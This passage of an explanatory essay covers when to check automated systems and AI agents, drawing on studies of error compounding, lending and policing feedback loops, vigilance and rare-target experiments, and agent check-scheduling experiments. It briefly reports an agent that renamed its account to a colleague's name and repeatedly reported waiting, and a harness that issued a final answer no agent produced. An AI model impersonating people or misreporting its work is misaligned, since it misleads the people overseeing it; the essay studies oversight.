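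An uncorrected error can make later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so harder tasks cannot explain the decline. Removing the earlier history reduced the effect, and versions of the Qwen3 model that reason before answering were not affected.

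Errors may also cluster in a few runs. Suppose 100-step runs average one error each, but the errors come in bursts of five. About 82% of runs are then error-free. A reviewer who reads five complete runs would find nothing wrong 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% if errors were independent. When errors cluster, it is better to read a few steps from many runs than every step of a few runs.

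AI agents seem to fail in clusters. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has had agents attempt the same tasks several times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business that capable models usually ran at a profit, though every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The survey describes independent compounding as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law.

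If failure became more likely as a task went on, reviewers could concentrate their checks near the end. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that the risk is constant, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord later concluded that the risk declines during a task. Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show which view is right. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. In the second, 24% of the remaining runs fail, because more of the runs on the riskier tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

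Zhao finds some evidence in the repeated attempts that the risk rises within a task for five leading models. This finding depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and the result from a newer set of METR's data depends on how METR estimated human working time. Scheduling checks around either pattern would be premature.

### Feedback through data

A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this as a missing-data problem, known as the selective labels problem. In 2012 the US online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so it could have repayment data for only about 14% of applications. None of the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660 led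 to a loan, so LendingClub's results for that year contain no information about whether such applicants would have repaid.

The missing outcomes hide wrongful refusals much better than wrongful approvals. Missed instalments eventually expose a model that approves people who can't repay, but no repayment record shows when it has refused people who would have repaid. Lenders train their models on loans they previously granted, as Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, so a pattern of wrongful refusals can persist through any number of retrainings.

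Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) looked at whether refused mortgage applicants fell behind on other credit products within 24 months. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated trading by following the market after the software rejects a trade. Neither method observes the missing outcome. Someone who keeps up with a credit card might still default on a mortgage, and the rejected trade might have moved the price if it had been made. A lender could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, accepting some extra defaults.

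Missing data can make an error grow in predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The model represents two areas as balls of two colours in an urn. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. For each crime they find, they add another ball of the same colour. They add none for the other area, however much crime takes place there that day.

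One of their simulations used two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. They estimated the true rates of drug-use incidents at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. The table shows three rounds of 100 days each, calculated from average results, with patrols in each round based on the records at its start.

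| After round | Records in first area | Records in second area | Patrols sent to first area next | The same share with the correction below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 609 | 379 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 836 | 487 | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 1,070 | 591 | 64.4% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 1,307 | 691 | 65.4% | 60.1% |

In the first round, the police spend 61.6 days in the first area, where they find 227 incidents, and 38.4 days in the second, where they find 108. The first area's share of the records rises, so it receives more patrols in the next round. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually receives all the patrols, even if a visit uncovers a crime 11% of the time there and 10% of the time in the other area. If the true rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting records. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect but don't eliminate it.

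Frequent reviews would not expose this error if reviewers compared the software's predictions with its own crime records, which come mostly from places where it sent the police. As with the Commonwealth Bank's calculator, reviewers would need an outside reference, such as the public health data behind the Oakland rates.

The proposed correction discards more records from the areas that receive more patrols. If the police spend 90% of their days in one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the first Oakland round, it would keep 87 of the 227 incidents from one area and 67 of the 108 from the other, which matches the ratio of the true rates. The patrol share then moves slowly towards 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing product, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated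 around the right ratio. They assumed that police find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they warn that the correction might not work otherwise.

### How errors spread in long agent tasks

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. They had an AI model read the log of each run and trace the failure to its earliest fault. They distinguish seven ways errors persist or spread, and a single run can involve several.

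| Dynamic | What happens | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of stored state | An agent keeps a wrong belief or record and reuses it | 74 |
| Missing records | The log lacks links needed to trace the fault | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps give more opportunities for an error | 38 |
| Drift | The work departs from its goal, plan or policy | 36 |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | 23 |
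| Exhausted resources | The run exceeds its budget, such as its time limit | 18 |
| External impact | Effects outside the agent remain after a restore | 0 |

Early checks probably help most against contamination and cascades. In the 88 runs in the study's larger collection, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 68 of all 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A reviewer who read that evidence early could have removed the error before other agents used it. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with planted errors provides stronger evidence that removing mistakes early can protect later steps, at least for models that are sensitive to their own history.

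A check can limit drift if the reviewer compares the work with the original request. It can also save resources when an agent is stuck. In a run from another benchmark, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read the first few reports could have ended the wait.

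Earlier checks do less to reduce repeated exposure, because the task still needs the same number of steps. Missing records require better logging, since a reviewer may not be able to trace the fault without it. A check can prevent external impact only if it comes before the action. The sample provides no evidence on this, because the agents worked in test environments and 92 of the runs did not touch any shared or outside system.

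The AI annotator judged that human review would have reached the fault in 33% of runs, compared with 74% for an independent AI judge that reads the unused evidence and 67% for a task definition fixed at the start. It made these judgements from logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In 59% of the 88 runs that had an earlier human label, the annotator placed the start of the fault within one step of that label. However, the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first fault.

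In 29 runs, an agent or an automatic check flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

### What remains after the system stops

Stopping a system prevents new errors, but the old ones can keep causing harm. When the credit bureau discovers its fault on day 30, the 600 false debts are still costing people $6,000 a day. If staff remove them at a steady rate over seven months, the time Equifax needed to remove its duplicate entries, the harm during the clean-up comes to about $640,000, seven times the $90,000 that built up before discovery. An earlier check would have left fewer records to clean up.

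Staff first have to find the contaminated records, including any that other systems have copied or used. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that store unverified claims and later treat them as premises, and proposes tracking the source of each claim. Staff could then start from a faulty source and trace every decision that relied on it. Without this information, they may have to recheck everything since the fault began, and they may not know when that was.

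Restoring a saved copy of the system fixes only some faults. In Wang and colleagues' sample, restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

A restored agent may also repeat an action that already took effect, such as a payment, because its memory no longer includes that action. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognise repeats.

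Some effects are beyond repair. Restoring the waiting agent's memory would not change its account name back, though an administrator could do that by hand. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential message. When the trading firm Knight Capital stopped its faulty software in 2012, it still held the unwanted positions the software had built up. A lender can offer a loan to a family it wrongly refused, but someone else may have bought the house by then. For actions like these, a person has to check the decision before it takes effect, because even a review an hour later may be too late.

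## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

The formulas for the best review interval treat q, the chance that a check finds a fault that is present, as a fixed number. When a person does the checking, q depends on how long they have been working, what else they have to do and how often they find anything, which itself depends on the interval. If a lender's system develops two faults a year and monthly reviewers catch both, one review in six finds a fault. With daily reviews, only about one in 180 does. Psychologists have measured the effects of long watches and rare signals on human checkers for some 80 years, mostly in experiments where they planted the signals themselves and could count the misses.

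### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock with a single pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

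The decline starts from very different levels. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people did at the beginning and on the kind of signal. An organisation that wants to predict how well its reviewers will do in the second hour should therefore first measure how well they do in the first ten minutes.

People who report fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or they may only have become less willing to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose every loan file gives a reviewer a certain level of suspicion, which averages 0 for good files and 2 for bad ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages in standard deviations, written d′, is 2. If she queries every file above 1, she catches 84% of the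 bad files and wrongly queries 16% of the good ones. If she raises her threshold to 2 after a dull hour, she catches only 50% of the bad files and wrongly queries 2% of the good ones, although her d′ is the same as before. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but the sensitivity of a review depends on the threshold as well.)

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the vigilance decrement, according to Klein and Feltmate's history of the dispute in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ fell in the vast majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in modern vigilance tasks raise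 so few false alarms that the false alarm count can hardly fall. A stricter threshold then reduces only correct detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, to increase false alarms. When they analysed only responses to targets and lures, the threshold still rose over time but d′ did not fall. Other researchers have disputed their methods. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of ability are artefacts, but think it unwarranted to rule out a real loss in every task.

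A third possibility is that people briefly stop paying attention altogether. Researchers found evidence of a loss of ability in a large set of online and laboratory data, but once the analysis allowed for these lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead.

For someone reading loan files, lapses of attention and a stricter threshold for reporting a problem are probably larger risks than a fall in sensitivity (d′). In the 1970s Parasuraman and Davies found that d′ fell mainly in tasks where something new appeared at least every 2.5 seconds and the observer had to compare it with a remembered standard. See and colleagues found losses in a wider range of tasks, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on a file works far more slowly than anyone in these experiments.

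### Watching automation while doing other work

Most people who oversee an automated system have other duties. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment on how those duties affect monitoring. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

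Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 worked on a flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. All the participants knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

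For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the group with varying reliability was significantly better in every block after that. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the participants' average detection rates as 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant.

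The automation made the same number of errors on average for both groups. At those detection rates, the person and the machine together would catch about 95% of malfunctions when reliability varied and about 81% when it was constant.

Among the people with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the machine missed two malfunctions per block or seven, so extra practice with failures doesn't explain why the variable group did better. The researchers had predicted this advantage because they thought that people settle early on a view of a device that always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it. When they switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up with the variable group.

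When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability had no effect. They could recognise a faulty gauge when they looked at one, so the low detection rate of 33% came from how they divided their attention.

Neville Moray argued in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003) that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone with three jobs has to look away from the gauges sometimes, and can miss a ten-second failure even when checking at sensible intervals. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that people looked less often than the best strategy required. This is a fair objection to many studies that only count misses, but it is weaker against the comparison between the two groups. Both groups had the same jobs, and the 1992 report found no significant difference in how well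 they did the other two, so the constant group could apparently have looked at the gauges more often without doing much worse at those jobs.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, the automation took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. Participants were to note any odd behaviour by the automation and report it after the block. They reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management, the most complex task. They may have noticed some of the others but forgotten them, since they had to wait until the end of the block to report.

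A stable credit model resembles the constant condition because it does much the same thing every month and the staff who review it also have other work.

### Rare errors

In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and were also less likely to report one that wasn't there.

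Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wider attention to how often people miss rare targets in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found a tool stopped searching sooner. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors instead of 7% has to read about a third more files to catch the same number.

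Fleck and Mitroff questioned the explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suggested that after pressing the "no" key hundreds of times, a person may press it again out of habit and notice the tool a moment too late. When they let people take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and his colleagues replied the same year in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. They used harder images and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. They concluded that rarity makes people adopt a stricter threshold for reporting a target but does not reduce their ability to see it.

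Evidence from professionals is consistent with this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to leave the overall rate of cancer almost unchanged. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap, although people may also read more carefully when they know they are in a study.

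Errors in a mature decision system tend to be rare. The workshop materials in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) include the argument that organisations use only AI systems that are very good at their task, so the remaining errors are very difficult for an overseer to detect. Improving a system can therefore reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, though it also leaves fewer errors to find.

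### How often people choose to look

In all these experiments, the researcher decided when the material appeared. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, instead let people work at their own pace and choose the interval between readings of a randomly changing signal. Each reading carried a penalty, and each prediction error carried a penalty proportional to its square. Participants tried to keep the total as low as possible, and Sheridan and Rouse could calculate the best strategy for comparison.

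People consistently departed from that strategy in several ways, including a tendency to avoid long intervals. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what beliefs about the signal would make sense of each person's choices. In the simple model of Sheridan's supervisor, for example, a person who checks twice as often as they should acts as if the process drifted four times as fast as it does.

These participants looked too often, whereas the people in the flight simulation seem to have looked too seldom. The difference may come from the tasks. Sheridan and Rouse's participants had only one thing to do and were penalized for every error. Those in the flight simulation had other tasks that needed constant attention, and they usually found nothing wrong when they checked the gauges. A bank reviewer's situation is closer to the flight simulation. If the tasks do explain the difference, reviewers asked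 to set their own interval between checks would probably make it too long.

### Looking, recognising and acting

A check can fail because the reviewer never looks at the evidence, looks at it but sees nothing wrong, or notices the problem but does nothing useful about it. Each of these failures needs its own remedy, but a detection rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

People easily spotted the same kind of failure when they had nothing else to do, so the constant-reliability group in the flight simulation missed failures mostly because they didn't look. In an office, the equivalent is a dashboard that nobody opens. Eye-tracking or a log of which files a reviewer opened can show whether people looked.

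A reviewer's failure to recognise an error is harder for others to detect, because the reviewer did open the file. The radiologists who missed planted cancers had the images in front of them. Better displays may not help much. In one of the AI-agent user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

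A thesis from Texas Tech University, *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement* (1987), points out that an observer can perceive a signal and still fail to respond correctly. The habitual "no" answers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment are a simple case. The analyst at the invented lender made a more serious error of this kind when she blamed the season for an alarm and opened no files for a week. A rule requiring her to open ten files on the day of every alarm might have helped, but more frequent reviews would not have.

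### Remedies and their evidence

In Mackworth's experiments, telling people to concentrate had no effect. A half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or eliminated the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. These results are good evidence for breaks and shorter sessions in fast, monotonous work. They support rotating reviewers between tasks only indirectly, because a reviewer who moves to another screening task is not resting.

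Another approach is to give the person the machine's job temporarily. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes, then returned them to the automation. In another group, only people whose monitoring had been poor did this. Both methods improved later monitoring. The lender could similarly have its reviewers decide 20 applications by hand every month, which would also keep them familiar with ordinary incomes and expenses. However, nobody in the experiment went longer than about an hour between turns, so it didn't test whether monthly turns are frequent enough.

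Planting test errors makes errors less rare. Suppose reviewers read 400 files a month and 0.5% are wrong, so they can expect two real errors. If the lender adds 20 files with planted errors, about 5% of what they read is wrong, and they find out immediately whether they judged each planted file correctly. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that the rate doesn't have to stay high all the time. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback gave people a better threshold for reporting a target, and they kept it during later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

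Planted errors also measure q, but the estimate is rough when there are few of them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that were planted. A reviewer who catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss that a calculator leaves out rent. The lender also has to make sure no planted file becomes a real loan.

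A reviewer can also judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's recommendation, including one that asked for their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away, but people liked them less. At Commonwealth Bank, a reviewer who had estimated an applicant's expenses from the application form would have had her own figure to compare with the calculator's zero for housing. The method takes nearly as long as deciding the case from scratch, so it suits a small sample better than a full review.

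### From a two-hour session to a monthly review

None of the vigilance experiments resembles a credit committee. A failure in the flight simulation lasted ten seconds, while the misread income field would have stayed in the files for months. A reviewer can also reread a file, ask a colleague or come back to it later. The vigilance decrement over half an hour is therefore weak evidence about someone who reads 50 files a month, unless she reads them all in one sitting.

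Researchers have also made tasks less realistic to get better measurements. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments that raised the number of false alarms or asked for a confidence rating after every response, neither of which happens in ordinary monitoring. Participants know that signals are coming because they have volunteered for an experiment about detecting them. Someone who has reviewed the same model for three years without finding a serious fault may not expect one, and a two-hour session can't reproduce that experience. It also can't show what happens when an experienced reviewer leaves, or when reporting a fault would embarrass a senior colleague.

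Many real faults are patterns across files, such as an unusual number of warehouse workers earning $24,000 a month. Participants who search for a tool in one image at a time do not practise noticing such patterns.

Of the three main findings, the rare-target effect has the best support outside the laboratory, because Evans and colleagues found it among radiologists doing their normal work over nine months. Complacency towards steady automation is plausible in monthly reviews, but the evidence comes from people who had worked with the system for a few hours at most. The effect could be weaker in professionals, who have more training and more to lose, or stronger, because they have had far longer to get used to a system that works.

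### When extra reviews find less

Most organisations have a fixed amount of staff time for reviews. If they double the number of reviews, each gets half the time, and reviewers find something less often. Both changes are likely to lower q.

The table gives an invented example in which a team has 20 hours a month for reviews. The third column assumes that q falls slowly at first and then quickly as reviews get shorter, because below a certain length the reviewer has no time to open the supporting documents. The fourth column is the chance that at least one of the month's n reviews finds a fault that has been there all month, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The last column is the mean delay, T(1/q − 1/2), for a 30-day month.

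| Reviews a month | Hours for each | q | Chance of finding the fault within the month | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 80% | 22.5 days |
| 2 | 10 | 0.70 | 91% | 13.9 days |
| 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 94% | 11.3 days |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 89% | 13.5 days |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 64% | 29.3 days |

Four reviews a month is the best choice here. With 20, the team works the same number of hours but is less likely to find the fault than with a single thorough review. Its log would still show five times as many completed reviews as the log of a team that does four.

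If one review catches an error with probability q, doubling the number of reviews raises total detection only if each new review catches it with a probability above 1 − √(1 − q). For a q of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.29. When q is small, the threshold is close to half of q. If every short review skips the same documents, the threshold is higher.

The lender could use planted errors to find the limit. It could run weekly reviews for three months and monthly reviews for the next three, with the same total hours and the same kinds of planted error. It could then compare how many errors the reviewers catch and how long each error lasts. It would need to plant many errors because the confidence intervals are wide.

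Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. With the same total review time, a team using the second system could spend about a third longer on each case it reviewed.

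## Experiments on when to check multi-step AI agents

An AI agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a picture works in a series of steps, so its user can set the review interval in steps instead of days. Checking every step may take longer than doing the task by hand, but if the user checks only at the end, a mistake at step 2 can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that chooses where to stop for a check, and tested it with 48 people.

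### How users repair a failed run

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a trip, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. When a run went wrong, most people followed the same cycle. They saw from the result that something was wrong (confirming), then read the log from the start until they found the first mistake (diagnosing). They told the agent what it had done wrong (correcting), and the agent repeated that step and every step after it (redoing).

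When users check later, they have more steps to read and redo. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take control at any moment, but six people said this still left them unsure when to look.

### The scheduling model

After each step, a run is correct if the agent has done every step so far properly, and wrong otherwise. The user has to check to find out which. If the run is correct after step i − 1, the agent gets step i right with probability pᵢ. A wrong run stays wrong until a check, however well the agent does the later steps, so this setup leaves out agents that repair their own mistakes.

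At each point, the model either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let c be the time a check takes, d the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, and r the time to redo one step. V(i) is the lowest expected time needed to finish from a verified step i. The expected time with the next check after step j is then:

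T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ F(m)·[(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct. F(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m, and the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j.

The user always spends c on the check. If the run is correct, the task continues from step j. If the first mistake was at step m, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and the calculation restarts from step m − 1 because the agent may fail again. The formula omits the time it takes to explain the mistake to the agent, since the user has to do that whenever the mistake comes to light. (The full model also allows different times for different steps.)

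V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible positions of the next check. The program works backwards from the final check, where V is zero because no work remains. It then finds the best plan for a user who has verified all but the last step, then all but the last two, and so on back to the start.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and c, d and r all equal 1. Without checks, about 32% of runs would be free of errors.

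A user who has verified four steps can only check after the fifth, so V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. V(4) is on both sides because the agent can get step 5 wrong again. The table applies the same formula to every position, with the best choice in each row in bold.

| Steps already verified | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
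|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. The first two steps contain a mistake 51% of the time, so checking them before the agent builds three more steps on them saves time. The last three steps contain a mistake only 35% of the time, and an extra check among them would take more time than it saved. If the user finds that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check is best made after step 3, though checking after step 2 again would take almost exactly as long.

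This plan takes 7.5 units of time on average. Checking every step takes 9.0, and checking only at the end takes 9.7.

The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. When the agent got 99% right, the model placed only one check, at the end. It also spaced checks further apart when each check took longer, and closer together around a group of error-prone steps.

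Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with checks at random steps. The best of these had as many checks as the model's schedule and took only slightly longer. So when all steps are about equally reliable, as they were in those simulations, imperfect placement adds little time if the number of checks is right.

### The test with 48 people

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced real agents with simulated ones to control the agents' speed and mistakes. The tasks were an 8-step shopping trip (with an assumed success rate of 87.5% per step), a 12-step image edit (91%) and a 16-step session of the cooking game Overcooked (93%). Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The mistake was in the same place both times, but the content differed.

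With intermediate checks, average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing, but it depended mostly on where the mistake was. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, and increased completion time by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

Real mistakes may often happen early in a run. Wang and colleagues found this in their own sample of failed runs, and they cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

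Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were simple, such as shopping, although agents often failed at those.

The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with that schedule than with a check after every step or a single check halfway through.

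Every paired trial also contained a mistake. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would contain none, and intermediate checks can only add time to those runs. The average saving in real use would therefore probably be smaller, unless most mistakes came early.

About 78% of the completion time was the agent's own working time, and users spent the rest confirming and diagnosing. A person who does something else while the agent works loses little when it has to redo ten steps, but loses concentration at every interruption. The model doesn't account for interruptions or for harm outside the task, such as a deleted file or an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

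### Mistakes that users miss

The scheduling model assumes that users always recognise a wrong run when they check it. The experiment measured time and preferences, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the participants caught.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington, describes three user studies that examined missed errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a log of its actions with screenshots.

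In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though a person was supervising. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

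The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each design had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

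The researchers then built the checklist into the full log and tested it on 12 new people, who each judged eight finished tasks. Half of the tasks had wrong results.

| | Original log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the user caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the user missed an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

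Accuracy rose by only two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, a sensitivity of about 54%. The gain came from good results that participants no longer rejected.

In the five-step example, about 68% of unchecked runs contain an error. If users caught only 54% of the wrong results in a single final check, about 31% of runs would still pass with an error. The experiments on rare targets suggest that users would probably catch a smaller share if the agent seldom failed.

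Some failures are hard to detect from the final answer alone. Wang and colleagues also examined Magentic-One, and in 26 of its 58 failed runs, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A user who read only that answer could easily have mistaken it for the agent's work.

Intermediate checks might improve people's sensitivity to errors because there is less to read each time. Zhou and colleagues found that each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end. Repeating their experiment with several check intervals and counting missed errors could show whether people also recognise more mistakes, which matters more than speed.

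### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also do some of the checking itself. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied this with a method from research on human disease. They followed a group of agents through a series of tasks, recorded what each agent chose to do, and compared later results.

The 106 agents ran on nine language models and each completed 20 data-analysis tasks. Jiang and Colditz recorded whether an agent looked at the data before deciding how to analyse them, for example by checking that body-mass figures were in valid units. Agents did this in 76% of the 2,120 tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30%.

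After accounting for the underlying model and the task, agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. Each standard deviation of extra checking was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong answer (odds ratio 0.82, 95% CI 0.67 to 0.98). For an agent that would otherwise fail 30% of the time, this corresponds to failing about 26% of the time.

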